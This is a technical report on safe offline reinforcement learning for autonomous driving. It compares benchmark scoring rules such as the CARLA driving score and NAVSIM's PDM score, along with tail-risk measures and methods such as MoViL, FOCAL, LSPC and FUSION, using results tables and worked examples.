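Li and colleagues' results for their safe-driving task are several years old but useful because they include reward, cost and success rate together. The last two methods in the table are offline methods, trained on 36,000 recorded time steps from human drivers who succeeded in 97% of their drives. The final column was added for this report and calculated from the published averages.

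| Method | Reward | Cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 points of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, cost subtracted from reward | 327 | 3.38 | 80% | 1.03 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 197 | 3.33 | 21% | 1.69 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, limit of 1 | 324 | 1.90 | 71% | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit of 1 | 270 | 1.82 | 48% | 0.68 |
| Constrained policy optimisation, limit of 1 | 194 | 1.71 | 21% | 0.88 |
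| Behaviour cloning | 102 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.98 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 156 | 6.82 | 11% | 4.36 |

The "Lagrangian" methods adjust the penalty for cost during training. All three methods with a cost limit of 1 exceeded it in the test. SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.90 and reached the destination in 71% of drives. A limit set for training is a target, so a test is needed to show whether the policy meets it.

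Behaviour cloning had the lowest cost in the table, at exactly 1.00, but arrived in only 1% of its drives. Under the usual rule, it would be the only policy labelled safe. Because the reward is mostly distance, the final column roughly shows cost per distance driven, and on that measure behaviour cloning is much worse than SAC-Lagrangian (0.98 against 0.59). Its cost per drive is low largely because it covered so little of the route.

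The ranking by distance is only approximate because reward includes bonuses for speed and arrival. Some averages also vary a good deal between training runs. For example, the cost of 1.71 for constrained policy optimisation has a standard deviation of 1.02. But road safety statistics routinely relate crashes to distance travelled, and a driving benchmark could easily do the same.

### The CARLA driving score

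Many benchmarks combine progress and safety in a single figure. The best known is the driving score of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark for complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. For each route, the score is:

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route the car completes, and P is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. The leaderboard averages the scores over all routes.

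Version 2.0 of the leaderboard multiplies P by a fixed factor for every infraction, so that P = Π pⱼ^nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and pⱼ is the factor for that type. Version 2.1 instead uses P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), with a coefficient cⱼ for each type. The main values are:

| Infraction | Factor in version 2.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 | P after one infraction in version 2.1 |
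|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

These weights take some account of what the car hits, which MetaDrive's cost does not. They still ignore how fast it was going.

The two versions score a single infraction almost identically, but their scores diverge as infractions accumulate. Suppose a policy hits one vehicle in every kilometre of a 10-kilometre route. In version 2.0, its score after 2 kilometres is 20 × 0.6² = 7.2. If it completes the route, with ten collisions, its score falls to 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6, so it would score about twelve times higher by stopping after 2 kilometres. In version 2.1, the same policy scores 8.3 after 2 kilometres and 12.5 at the end. Stopping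 early no longer raises its score, though whether a policy that hits a vehicle every kilometre should score higher for continuing is a separate question.

Both versions allow progress to make up for collisions. In version 2.0, a car that completes its route but hits another vehicle scores 100 × 0.60 = 60, the same as a car that drives 60% of the route without an infraction and then stops for good. In either version, a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without an infraction.

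A passenger would consider both the drive that hits a pedestrian and the clean but incomplete drive failures, but only the first may have killed somebody. The two score the same because of the weights, and different weights would only change which drives tie. If the factor for hitting a pedestrian were 0.1, a completed route with one such collision would score the same as a clean drive that covered a tenth of the route. If the factor were zero, a car that hit a pedestrian would score no better than one that never moved.

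### NAVSIM's PDM score

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real city driving, takes the approach of setting some factors to zero. It asks a policy for a path over the next four seconds, and simulates the car along it. The result is the PDM score, named after a planner called the Predictive Driver Model:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC (no at-fault collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. The terms in brackets are EP, TTC and C. EP is progress along the route, between 0 and 1. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision on its current course, and C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within bounds.

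The score thus addresses two of the omissions described above. It accounts for fault, so a stationary car hit from behind can keep its full score, and it includes a form of near miss. An at-fault collision with another road user makes the whole product zero, however much progress the car has made.

Among paths that avoid a collision, a gain in progress can still offset a loss in safety, and vice versa. A car that makes full progress and drives comfortably but fails the time-to-collision test scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.58, the same as a car that makes no progress but passes the other tests, (0 + 5 + 2) / 12.

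NAVSIM's second version uses an extended PDM score, which adds multipliers for driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights. In the weighted part, progress and time to collision now have a weight of 5 each, while lane keeping and two comfort measures have a weight of 2 each. The weighted sum is divided by 16, so the near miss and the motionless car from the example above now both score 11/16, or 0.69. If the human driver in the recording failed a test, the policy loses no points for failing it in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car for crossing a line to get round a parked lorry, but it may also excuse a policy for repeating the human's mistake.

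Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and neither are driving scores from the two versions of the CARLA Leaderboard, so a score means little unless its version is given.

### One score or two?

The main argument for a single score is that developers have to choose between policies. If one policy is faster and the other safer, a table with separate columns for reward and cost does not show which is better overall. Every driver accepts some risk in order to arrive, so a rate of exchange exists whether or not anyone states it, and publishing a formula lets others criticise it. A combined score can also prevent a policy from winning on safety by barely moving, which can happen with separate columns if readers look only at the cost.

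Under a strict limit of 10, a policy with an average cost of 9.9 counts as safe and one with 10.1 counts as unsafe, although a test of 60 drives could not reliably tell them apart. If a researcher then ranks the safe policies by reward alone, a developer has no reason to reduce the cost any further once it is under the limit.

Su and colleagues argue for keeping reward and cost separate because cost determines which policies are acceptable, while reward ranks the acceptable ones. They also note that a wrong prediction of cost can make the car crash, whereas a wrong prediction of reward makes it slower. Liu and colleagues similarly rank compliance with the safety limit above reward. They add that, in practice, training on a fixed mixture of reward and cost often produces policies that are either reckless or too timid.

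Brahmanage and Kumar's work suggests separating the costs further. Their method can give each kind of cost its own limit and allows only actions that are acceptable under all of them. A developer could set one limit for collisions and another for speeding, so that less speeding would not hide an increase in crashes, as it could in the invented drive with a total of 62.

A combined score is hard to avoid when ranking competition entries, and it does little harm if the organisers publish its parts. But it is poor evidence of safety, because a car that hits a vehicle on every route and a car that never hits anything can both have a driving score of 60. Anyone deciding whether to allow those cars on the road should treat them differently, and so needs separate collision figures and the distance driven.

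### Averages and the worst drives

Reporting only the average cost can mislead readers, even if the cost counts the right events. For example, three hypothetical policies could all have an average cost of 5 per drive. The first has a cost of 5 in every drive, the second has a cost of 50 in one drive out of ten and zero in the rest, and the third has a cost of 500 in one drive out of a hundred and zero in the rest.

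| Policy | Average cost | Share of drives with a cost above 10 | Average of the worst 5% of drives | Average of the worst 1% of drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost every time | 5 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| Bad drive one time in ten | 5 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Disaster one time in a hundred | 5 | 1% | 100 | 500 |

With a limit of 5, all three policies have a normalised cost of exactly 1 and count as safe. The average only loosely limits how often drives can have high costs. Because cost is never negative, a policy with an average of 5 can have a cost of 50 or more in at most a tenth of its drives, and 500 or more in at most a hundredth. The second and third policies reach these bounds exactly, so the average alone can't give tighter ones.

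A chance constraint limits how often a drive goes badly. It has the form:

Pr(C > κ) ≤ δ

Here C is the total cost of a single drive, and δ (delta) is the share of drives whose cost may exceed the limit κ. With κ = 10 and δ = 1%, the first and third policies comply and the second does not. The constraint is easy to understand, but it ignores how far a drive goes over the limit, so the third policy would still comply if its disasters cost 5,000.

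Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst drives are. At level α (alpha), it is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of drives, so the 95% CVaR is the figure in the fourth column of the table. A formula that developers can use in training is:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

Here η (eta) is a threshold, and the second term is the average amount by which costs exceed it, divided by the fraction of outcomes in the worst group. For the third policy at the 95% level, the best threshold is zero, and the formula gives 0 + 5 / 0.05 = 100. The third policy is the most dangerous by CVaR, while the second is the most dangerous by the chance constraint. Which measure matters more depends on whether frequent minor trouble or a rare catastrophe is the greater concern, and for a car it is usually sensible to report both.

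Some work on offline training does address single drives as well as the average. Su and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their method keeps the cost of a drive within κ with a probability of at least:

1 − exp(−m² / (2HC²_max))

In this expression, m is the safety margin that remains after allowing for errors in predicted cost, H is the number of time steps and C_max is the highest possible cost per step. They also prove that the average cost is at most κ − m. A chance constraint requires a probability of this kind, but the guaranteed probability is low for a long drive. Cost cannot be negative, so m can be no larger than the cost limit κ. With 1,000 steps, the maximum length of a drive in DSRL, a limit of 10 and a highest cost of 1 per step, the guaranteed probability is at most 4.9%. With a limit of 40, it is at most 55%. The policy may do far better in practice, but the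 theorem does not establish this.

Measuring the worst drives also takes more tests than measuring the average. Three training runs with 20 drives each make 60 drives, and the worst 1% of 60 is less than one drive. If all three runs produced the third policy from the table, there would be about a 55% chance of seeing no disaster in the 60 drives, in which case the researchers would report an average cost of zero. The "plus or minus" figures beside published costs do not solve this. In the FOCAL paper, for example, they give the spread between three training runs, each already averaged over its drives, which largely hides one terrible drive among twenty good ones.

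Tail measures also depend on how the cost is defined. If each time step of collision or speeding adds 1, a drive with a single high-speed impact lasting one step may rank below harmless drives with a few seconds of speeding, and so fall outside the worst 5%. For crashes, it is simpler to report the share of drives with any collision, the distance driven per collision and the speed of each impact.

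## How offline training tries to keep safety cost low

In offline training, a policy can learn about danger only from the recorded drives and the costs attached to them. In 2024 Liu and colleagues compared seven methods on DSRL's nine driving tasks. Newer methods have done better, but researchers still use these seven as baselines, and they show the typical failures clearly.

| Method | How it treats cost | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
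|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | Ignores it and copies every drive | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | Copies only the drives within the limit | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| BCQ-Lag | Puts an adjustable price on estimated cost | 0.54 | 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | Puts an adjustable price on estimated cost | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| CPQ | Penalises unsafe and unfamiliar actions | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights recorded actions to meet the limit | 0.58 | 2.77 |
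| CDT | Takes a target reward and cost as inputs | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Four of the seven averaged within the limit, with a normalised cost below 1, but BEAR-Lag and CPQ did so by hardly moving.

### Copying only the safe drives

BC-Safe is the simplest method. The developer adds up the cost of each recorded drive, discards the drives that exceed the limit and trains a policy to copy the rest. Because the method doesn't estimate future cost, it avoids the errors such estimates can introduce. In Liu and colleagues' test, it cut the average cost by almost three quarters compared with copying every drive, but it also cut the reward by more than half.

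Filtering out whole drives wastes data, since a drive that goes wrong in its last second may contain a minute of good driving. Koirala and colleagues add that the method needs enough safe drives, and that every change of limit requires selecting drives and training again.

Copying safe drives does not guarantee safe driving either. On the hard road with sparse traffic, BC-Safe's average cost was 3.25 times the limit. Once a policy drifts away from the safe drives, it reaches situations that those drives don't cover. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of copying on a real wheeled robot that had to cross an arena with two obstacles. A policy trained only on an operator's careful runs took 36 seconds on average to reach the goal, while the other methods took 16 or 17. It still came too close to an obstacle in 3.8% of time steps and reached the goal without a collision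 in only eight of ten trials.

Koirala and colleagues' own method, LSPC (latent safety-prioritised constraints), keeps all the drives but copies some actions more than others. It first trains a network to estimate the future cost Q_c(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and another to estimate the usual future cost V_c(s) in that state. Each recorded action then gets the weight:

weight = exp(k(V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a)))

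With k = 1, an action whose expected cost is 2 lower than usual counts 7.4 times as much as a typical action, and one whose expected cost is 2 higher counts 0.14 times as much. LSPC uses the weighted data to train a generator that turns a short random code into an action. Codes near zero produce the most typical low-cost actions. Another network then learns to pick the code within a fixed range around zero that earns the most reward. A wider range allows higher reward but also less cautious actions.

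The weakness of this design is its exponential weighting. With k = 1, an error of 1 in the estimated difference changes an action's weight by a factor of 2.7, so a few badly judged actions can dominate training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which introduced FOCAL, proves that the variance of such training updates grows exponentially with the estimation error. Developers usually cap the weights, but then all actions at the cap count the same.

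### Putting a price on cost

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag extend two general methods of offline reinforcement learning, BCQ and BEAR, which keep a policy's actions close to the recorded ones. "Lag" stands for Lagrangian, after the multiplier λ (lambda) that serves as the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats these steps:

1. One network updates its estimate Q_r(s, a) of future reward, and another updates its estimate Q_c(s, a) of future cost.
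2. The policy shifts towards actions with a high value of Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a), while staying close to the recordings.
3. The algorithm compares the policy's estimated average cost Ĉ with the limit κ and adjusts the price.

In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ))

Here η (eta) sets the size of each adjustment to the penalty weight. The weight rises when the estimated cost Ĉ is above the limit, which makes the policy more careful, and falls when Ĉ is below it. When a policy trains by driving in a simulator, Ĉ can come from actual violations. In offline training it comes from the cost network, so the penalty weight depends on an estimate that may be wrong.

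Suppose the limit on average safety cost is 10 and a policy's true average is 15, but the network estimates 9. Training lowers the penalty weight, eventually to zero, and the policy's true cost stays 50% over the limit. If the network instead overestimates every cost by 12, even a parked car appears to exceed the limit. The penalty weight then keeps rising until reward has little influence and the car doesn't move.

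Liu and colleagues identify estimating cost accurately as the main difficulty for methods that rely on estimated future cost. They observe that small biases in the estimates rarely matter in ordinary offline reinforcement learning. If a network overestimates every reward by 20%, the best action still ranks highest. Cost estimates, however, have to be accurate in absolute terms because training compares them with a fixed limit. Random errors also do harm, because training favours actions with underestimated costs just as it favours those with overestimated rewards.

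The 2024 averages fit this explanation, since BCQ-Lag's cost was twice the limit and BEAR-Lag was almost stationary, but they do not measure how wrong the cost estimates were.

CPQ (constraints penalised Q-learning) is designed to avoid underestimating the safety cost of unfamiliar actions. It deliberately raises the estimated cost of actions that look unlike the recorded ones, and uses the cost estimates to screen out unsafe actions while it improves the policy. An unfamiliar manoeuvre therefore gets a high cost estimate even if the recorded data contain no evidence that it is unsafe.

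On driving tasks, CPQ typically becomes so cautious that the vehicle barely moves. Its average normalised reward was −0.06 in Liu and colleagues' tests and in both of the November 2026 comparisons described below. CPQ can also be unsafe. In one of DSRL's robot tasks, where a small vehicle has to press buttons, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. A penalty on unfamiliar actions therefore does not reliably prevent underestimates of cost.

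### Asking for a drive with a given cost

CDT (constrained decision transformer) learns to drive without estimating future cost. For each recorded moment, the developer calculates how much reward and how much cost followed in the rest of that drive. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, then learns to predict the recorded action from these two totals and the last few moments of driving.

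Before a test drive, the developer sets targets for total reward and total cost, such as 300 and 5. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred, so the policy's inputs are always the amounts remaining. With CDT, a developer can therefore change the cost limit without retraining the policy.

The difficulty is that a developer can request a combination that the recordings hardly contain. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out what CDT would learn from unlimited data. For a target F, made up of a reward and a cost, the policy would be:

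π(a | s) = π_β(a | s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

Here π_β(a | s) is the share of recorded drivers who took action a in state s, P(F | s, a) is the probability that their drives then met the target, and P(F | s) is the same probability over all actions. The formula selects the actions after which drives met the target.

A hypothetical junction shows how this can go wrong. In 1,000 recorded drives, 690 drivers waited, earning little reward at no safety cost. The other 310 crossed quickly and earned a high reward, but 300 of them incurred a cost. If the developer asks for a high reward at zero cost, only the 10 lucky crossings match, so a car following the formula would cross quickly every time and incur a cost about 97% of the time.

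Bai and colleagues prove that the gap between the requested and the actual result is at most proportional to ε(1/α + 2)H². H is the number of steps in a drive, α is the smallest probability, over starting states, that a recorded drive meets the target, and ε is the probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result. The term in brackets is 4 if half the drives meet the target and 102 if one in a hundred does. To address this, they give more weight in training to recorded drives that combine high reward with low cost, and add a penalty for estimated cost, although CDT was designed to work without cost estimates.

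### Working out which states are still safe

The methods described so far limit total or average cost. FISOR, FOCAL and MoViL instead look for feasible states, from which the vehicle can still avoid every future violation.

Wang and Zhang, who introduced MoViL (monotone viability learning), find the feasible states by elimination. The starting set K₀ contains every state in which no violation is occurring. Each round then removes the states from which no action leads back into the set:

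K_{k+1} = K_k ∩ Pre(K_k)

Pre(K_k) stands for all states with at least one action that is certain to lead into K_k. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the car can stay safe for the next k steps. Wang and Zhang prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the sets shrink towards the set of states from which the car can stay safe forever.

Suppose a car cannot steer around a broken-down vehicle ahead. In each one-second step, it can cut its speed by up to 5 m/s and then travels at its new speed. At 15 m/s and 12 metres from the obstacle, it has not hit anything, so its state belongs to K₀. Braking as hard as possible takes it to 10 m/s with 2 metres left, which is also in K₀. The next step from there covers at least 5 metres, so the first round removes that second state. The second round removes the original state, because none of its possible next states remains in the set.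 If the car had started 16 metres away at the same speed, it could have stopped with a metre to spare, and its state would have stayed in the set.

This calculation requires knowing what every action does. MoViL has only recordings, so it approximates each round as follows:

1. It labels a recorded step as good if it involved no violation and ended in the current set.
2. It trains a network to estimate, for each state, the probability that the recorded drivers' next step was good.
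3. It removes states for which this probability is below 10%.
4. It puts back any state from which a recorded drive actually continued without a violation for as many steps as there have been rounds.

The fourth step is there because removing a state makes the states that lead to it look less safe, so mistaken removals spread. A state kept by mistake can still be removed later. In the benchmark tests, Wang and Zhang ran between 20 and 100 rounds, which at ten steps a second means looking 2 to 10 seconds ahead.

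The policy copies the top fifth, by reward, of the recorded drives that had a cost of at most 10. Before each action, two other networks each estimate the probability that the action leads back into the set. If the lower estimate is at least 99%, the car carries out the action. Otherwise, it chooses whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost.

FISOR and FOCAL represent feasibility with a number instead of a shrinking set. In FOCAL's version, each state has a violation value h of −1 if it is safe and 25 if it is not. A network learns the hazard of each action from the rule:

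Q_h(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V_h(s′))

Here s′ is the next state and V_h(s′) is approximately the lowest hazard among the recorded actions in that state. A state with a hazard of zero or less counts as feasible. Both methods train the policy to seek reward in feasible states and to reduce future violations in the others, while staying close to the recorded actions.

With FOCAL's discount factor γ of 0.99, a perfectly learned hazard would turn positive 324 steps before an unavoidable violation. At ten steps a second that is about 32 seconds, which is ample for most situations on the road, so errors in the trained networks are probably a bigger concern than the discount.

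Wang and Zhang measured those errors on a simulated car that circles an obstacle at constant speed, a problem simple enough to solve numerically. MoViL accepted 0.42% of the unsafe states and rejected 0.62% of the safe ones. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected 5.5% of the safe ones. The training data suited the problem well, with 200,000 recorded steps and many starts close to the obstacle.

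Harder tasks produce many more errors. The FOCAL paper reports how often its hazard network approved an action at a step that was later followed by a violation. The rate was between 12.5% and 25.7% on three robot tasks. The policy's later actions may have caused some of these violations, but the paper concludes that FOCAL cannot guarantee safety in each state.

### Driving results in November 2026

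Two papers published that month tested feasibility methods on DSRL's driving tasks. The table gives averages over the nine tasks, with 60 test drives per task. The two cost columns are not directly comparable because the limits differ.

| Method | Reward, Wang and Zhang | Cost, limit of 10 | Reward, FOCAL paper | Cost, limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 0.64 | 4.37 | 0.59 | 7.48 |
| CPQ | −0.06 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
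| CDT | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| LSPC | 0.71 | 1.09 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| FOCAL | not tested | not tested | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| MoViL | 0.58 | 0.03 | not tested | not tested |

MoViL had by far the best combination of reward and cost in its own test. Its cost averaged about 0.3 per drive and stayed far below the limit on all nine tasks. LSPC earned more reward but exceeded the limit on four of the tasks.

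FOCAL also stayed within its limit on every driving task, but its average reward was slightly lower than FISOR's and its average cost was almost three times as high. FOCAL does better than FISOR on several robot tasks. It is also much faster because it generates an action in a single pass, while FISOR uses a diffusion model that refines each action many times. On a simulated walking robot, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to run 1,000 steps and FISOR took about 18 seconds.

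LSPC's results depend heavily on who ran the test. Koirala and colleagues reported a reward of 0.72 and a normalised cost of 0.29, well within the limit, but they averaged over three limits. Before normalisation, the average cost was about 5.0 per drive, compared with 6.1 in the FOCAL paper and 10.9 in Wang and Zhang's test, where FISOR's cost was also higher. Either Wang and Zhang's test was harsher, which would make MoViL's low cost more impressive, or they did not get the older methods to perform as well as other researchers did.

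It is also unclear how much of MoViL's success in driving comes from the feasibility check. On eight robot tasks, Wang and Zhang ran the copied policy without the check, and it earned the most reward with a cost close to, but within, the limit. They do not report this comparison for driving, where a good part of the result may come from carefully selecting the drives to copy.

### How much depends on the recordings

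The same algorithm can succeed or fail depending on its data. Li and colleagues trained policies with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the recordings do not contain. When trained on 300,000 time steps of expert driving, CQL policies reached the destination in 72% of test drives, compared with 13% for behaviour cloning. When trained on the 36,000 time steps from human drivers described earlier, they reached it in only 11%, even though those drivers nearly always arrived. Good driving in the recordings was therefore not enough by itself, but the comparison does not show whether the amount of data or the kind of driver mattered more, because both changed together.

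Liu and colleagues varied the data more systematically, though only on robot tasks. Most methods had a lower cost when trained on more recordings. When the researchers removed recordings with high reward and low cost, so that most of the remaining examples of success were dangerous, cost and reward both tended to rise. They also made some dangerous recordings look safe and rewarding, after which CPQ in particular had a much lower reward and a much higher cost.

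DSRL's recordings come from policies that the researchers trained in simulation under many different cost limits. Unlike recordings of real traffic, they contain plenty of violations for a cost network to learn from. Liu and colleagues also chose each method's settings by running the policies in the simulator, so the "offline" results depended on some test driving, which a developer with only road recordings could not do.

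*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines offline training on data that contains no safety violations. It describes a robot whose operator stops it just before each collision, so the recordings end in states that look safe but would have led to a crash within moments. Test drives with a human ready to take over would leave violations out of the data in the same way.

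The researchers removed every violation from the data for 17 robot tasks. FISOR then had no examples of violations to learn from, and its safety cost averaged 10.7 times the limit and exceeded it on all 17 tasks. Behaviour cloning copied only moments without a violation, but many of those moments came just before one. Its safety cost averaged 4.4 times the limit and also exceeded it on every task.

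Their method, PROCO, supplies the missing violations from imagination:

1. A large language model turns a written description of the danger into a program that labels states as unsafe, with some margin. The researchers check the program against the safe recordings and up to 100 unsafe examples.
2. A second model learns from the recordings how the robot moves.
3. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates a few steps ahead and keeps the sequences that end in danger.
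4. An existing method such as FISOR learns feasibility from the recordings and the imagined violations together.

With this addition, FISOR's average cost fell to 0.60 times the limit, and it stayed within the limit on 15 of the 17 tasks, but its reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Simulating further ahead made the robots less safe in navigation tasks, where the learned model of movement was less accurate. Traffic is even harder to predict, and Xue and colleagues did not test driving.

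A policy may need only a few examples of violations to learn to avoid them. The FOCAL paper describes training policies for three robot tasks on only the fifth of the recordings with the lowest safety cost, which still included some violations. These policies incurred no safety cost, but on two of the tasks they earned far less reward than policies trained on all the recordings (0.46 instead of 0.81, and 0.27 instead of 0.83).

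Seo and colleagues' method, DexDICE, uses no cost labels. It learns from ten safe drives, ten high-performing drives that may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled collection. It imitates the high-performing drives only where their actions resemble something in the safe drives. On the nine driving tasks, it averaged a reward of 0.50 and a normalised cost of 0.69, and stayed within the cost limit on seven. Imitating the high-performing drives alone gave a reward of 0.76 and a cost of 1.68. On the wheeled robot, DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle.

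### Assumptions that a new environment can break

Several of these methods come with theorems, but the theorems rest on conditions that may not hold on an unfamiliar road.

The part of MoViL's theory on how the sets shrink allows for chance, but the part on recovering them from recordings assumes deterministic transitions, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. This need not hold in traffic, where a driver who sees a car begin to merge may brake one day and accelerate the next. Bai and colleagues' result for CDT allows only a small departure from determinism, and the error grows with the square of the length of the drive.

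MoViL's 10% threshold does not distinguish skill from luck. If the one recorded driver in ten who brakes always escapes and the rest crash, the state is feasible and belongs in the set. But if every driver does the same thing and one in ten escapes by luck, the network estimates the same probability and also keeps the state. The rule that restores states after a trouble-free recorded drive has the same weakness, because it restores a state even when the driver escaped by luck.

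The theorem also requires coverage, meaning that safe actions must make up a minimum share of the recorded drivers' actions throughout the feasible region that MoViL is meant to recover. With a threshold of 10%, the method may discard a state in which only one driver in fifty made the swerve that avoids a crash, making the policy too cautious. A worse problem arises in a new environment, where the car meets states that resemble nothing in the recordings. The theorem assumes a bound on the network's error in every state it evaluates, but there is no reason to expect such a bound without data from similar states.

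DexDICE's guarantee of zero unsafe behaviour likewise assumes that the drives treated as safe are safe and that a classifier can separate them from the rest. The guarantee covers only an ideal policy that never leaves the region the classifier accepts. Seo and colleagues state that it does not cover the policy they trained, which can produce any action.

Koirala and colleagues prove that LSPC's expected discounted cost exceeds the limit by at most:

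(2C_max / (1 − γ)²) × (√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2))

C_max is the highest cost of a single step, ε₁ measures how far the trained policy is from the safe policy learned from the data, and ε₂ measures how far that safe policy is from the best possible one. With γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, the first factor is 20,000. The discounted cost of a drive is already limited to 100, so the bound is informative only if the term with the square roots is below 0.005, which would require the three policies to be almost identical. On an unfamiliar road, the best policy may be quite different from anything in the recordings.

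Finally, these results all assume that actions have the same effects when the policy is used as they did in the recordings. The car travelling at 15 m/s, 16 metres from the obstacle, was safe because it could slow by 5 m/s each second. On a wet road where it can slow by only 3 m/s each second, it would be travelling at 12 m/s with 4 metres left after the first step, and would hit the obstacle in the next. A network trained on dry roads would have classified its starting state as feasible.

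## A driving policy tested in denser traffic than it learned from

Denser traffic can make a learned policy perform worse, much as a wet road can. Lin and colleagues tested this with FUSION, an offline method they published in 2023 and revised in 2024. Newer methods have appeared since, but the study is still worth examining because it states exactly how it computes safety cost and reports the success rate alongside it. From these, a reader can estimate that most of the safety cost comes from speeding.

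### The recordings

The training data consisted of 2,000 drives from MetaDrive on six road layouts, with over 400,000 time steps. The recorded drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for keeping a sensible speed and distance behind the vehicle in front. Lin and colleagues varied how hard the cars accelerated and braked to make some drivers more aggressive than others.

An average drive lasted about 200 steps, or about 20 seconds if each step took 0.1 seconds. The paper does not give the length of a step, but 0.1 seconds per action is the default in ALF, a software library that can run MetaDrive.

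In tests, the policy that produced the recordings reached its destination in 81% of drives, with an average safety cost of 16.02. The researchers set a cost limit of 1 for the offline reinforcement learning methods they compared with FUSION, so any method that simply copied the recordings would far exceed that limit.

### How FUSION learns

FUSION builds on the same idea as CDT, which takes a target reward and cost as inputs. It treats a drive as a sequence of steps, each made up of the reward still to come, the cost still to come, the state and the action. The state includes 240 laser distances, the car's motion and position on its route, and an overhead image of the road with the recent paths of nearby vehicles.

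A transformer learns to predict all four entries from the steps before them. Its training error is the sum of four parts:

L = L_reward + L_cost + L_action + L_state

Plain imitation would use only L_action. The other three parts make the network learn what the action leads to, including how the surrounding traffic moves next.

The second component concerns how the network represents a state internally. Lin and colleagues define the distance between two states s₁ and s₂ as:

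d(s₁, s₂) = E[ |r₁ − r₂| + λ|c₁ − c₂| + γW₂(p₁, p₂) ]

r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the policy's next action in each state, c₁ and c₂ are the costs, and p₁ and p₂ are the predicted distributions of the next state. W₂, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far apart these distributions are. The weight λ sets how much a difference in cost matters, and γ is the discount factor. Training adjusts the network's codes for the two states until the distance between the codes matches d.

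Suppose a car approaches a roundabout twice, with another vehicle about to enter at the same point each time. On the second approach, a lorry is also driving away on a side road. The images differ, but the rewards, costs and what is likely to happen next are almost the same, so the two codes should be close together. If the lorry were instead braking in front of the car, the codes should be far apart. Training the policy this way is meant to make it ignore differences that don't affect driving, and so drive better in scenes it was not trained on.

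FUSION also changes how the targets evolve during a drive. Like CDT, it subtracts each step's reward and cost from the totals that remain, but it then compares the results with its own predictions R̂ and Ĉ:

R_t = max(R̂_t, R_{t−1} − r_t)

C_t = min(Ĉ_t, C_{t−1} − c_t)

If the car has a cost allowance of 0.8 left and the network predicts it will need only 0.3, the allowance drops to 0.3 and can never rise again, though the reward target can. This lets the policy seek more reward without accepting more cost, but it may also push the targets towards combinations of high reward and low cost that are rare in the recordings. Bai and colleagues analysed this weakness in CDT.

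### Results in familiar and denser traffic

The first test, which the researchers call policy mismatch, measures whether a method can learn to drive well from flawed recordings. The second, dynamics mismatch, uses traffic 1.5 times as dense as in the training environments. A drive ends when the car collides or leaves the road, or after 1,000 steps. It succeeds if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

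| Method | Type | Cost, flawed-data test | Success | Cost, denser traffic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe BC | Imitation | 12.79 | 47% | 9.44 | 12% |
| ICIL | Imitation | 11.07 | 76% | 7.29 | 32% |
| GSA | Imitation | 13.18 | 34% | 11.88 | 3% |
| BNN | Imitation | 4.46 | 74% | 19.16 | 59% |
| BEAR-Lag | Offline reinforcement learning | 4.46 | 72% | 7.86 | 32% |
| BCQ-Lag | Offline reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
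| CPQ | Offline reinforcement learning | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION | Offline reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |

Safe BC copies only drives that count as safe. ICIL, GSA and BNN are imitation methods designed to build more general descriptions of the scene. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag apply an adjustable penalty to estimated safety cost, while CPQ penalises unfamiliar actions.

BCQ-Lag's results show why a policy needs testing outside its training conditions. The policy met the cost limit in the flawed-data test and succeeded in 79% of drives. In denser traffic, its cost was seven times as high and its success rate halved, but its average reward rose from 111 to 123. A developer who watched only the reward would have concluded that the policy coped well.

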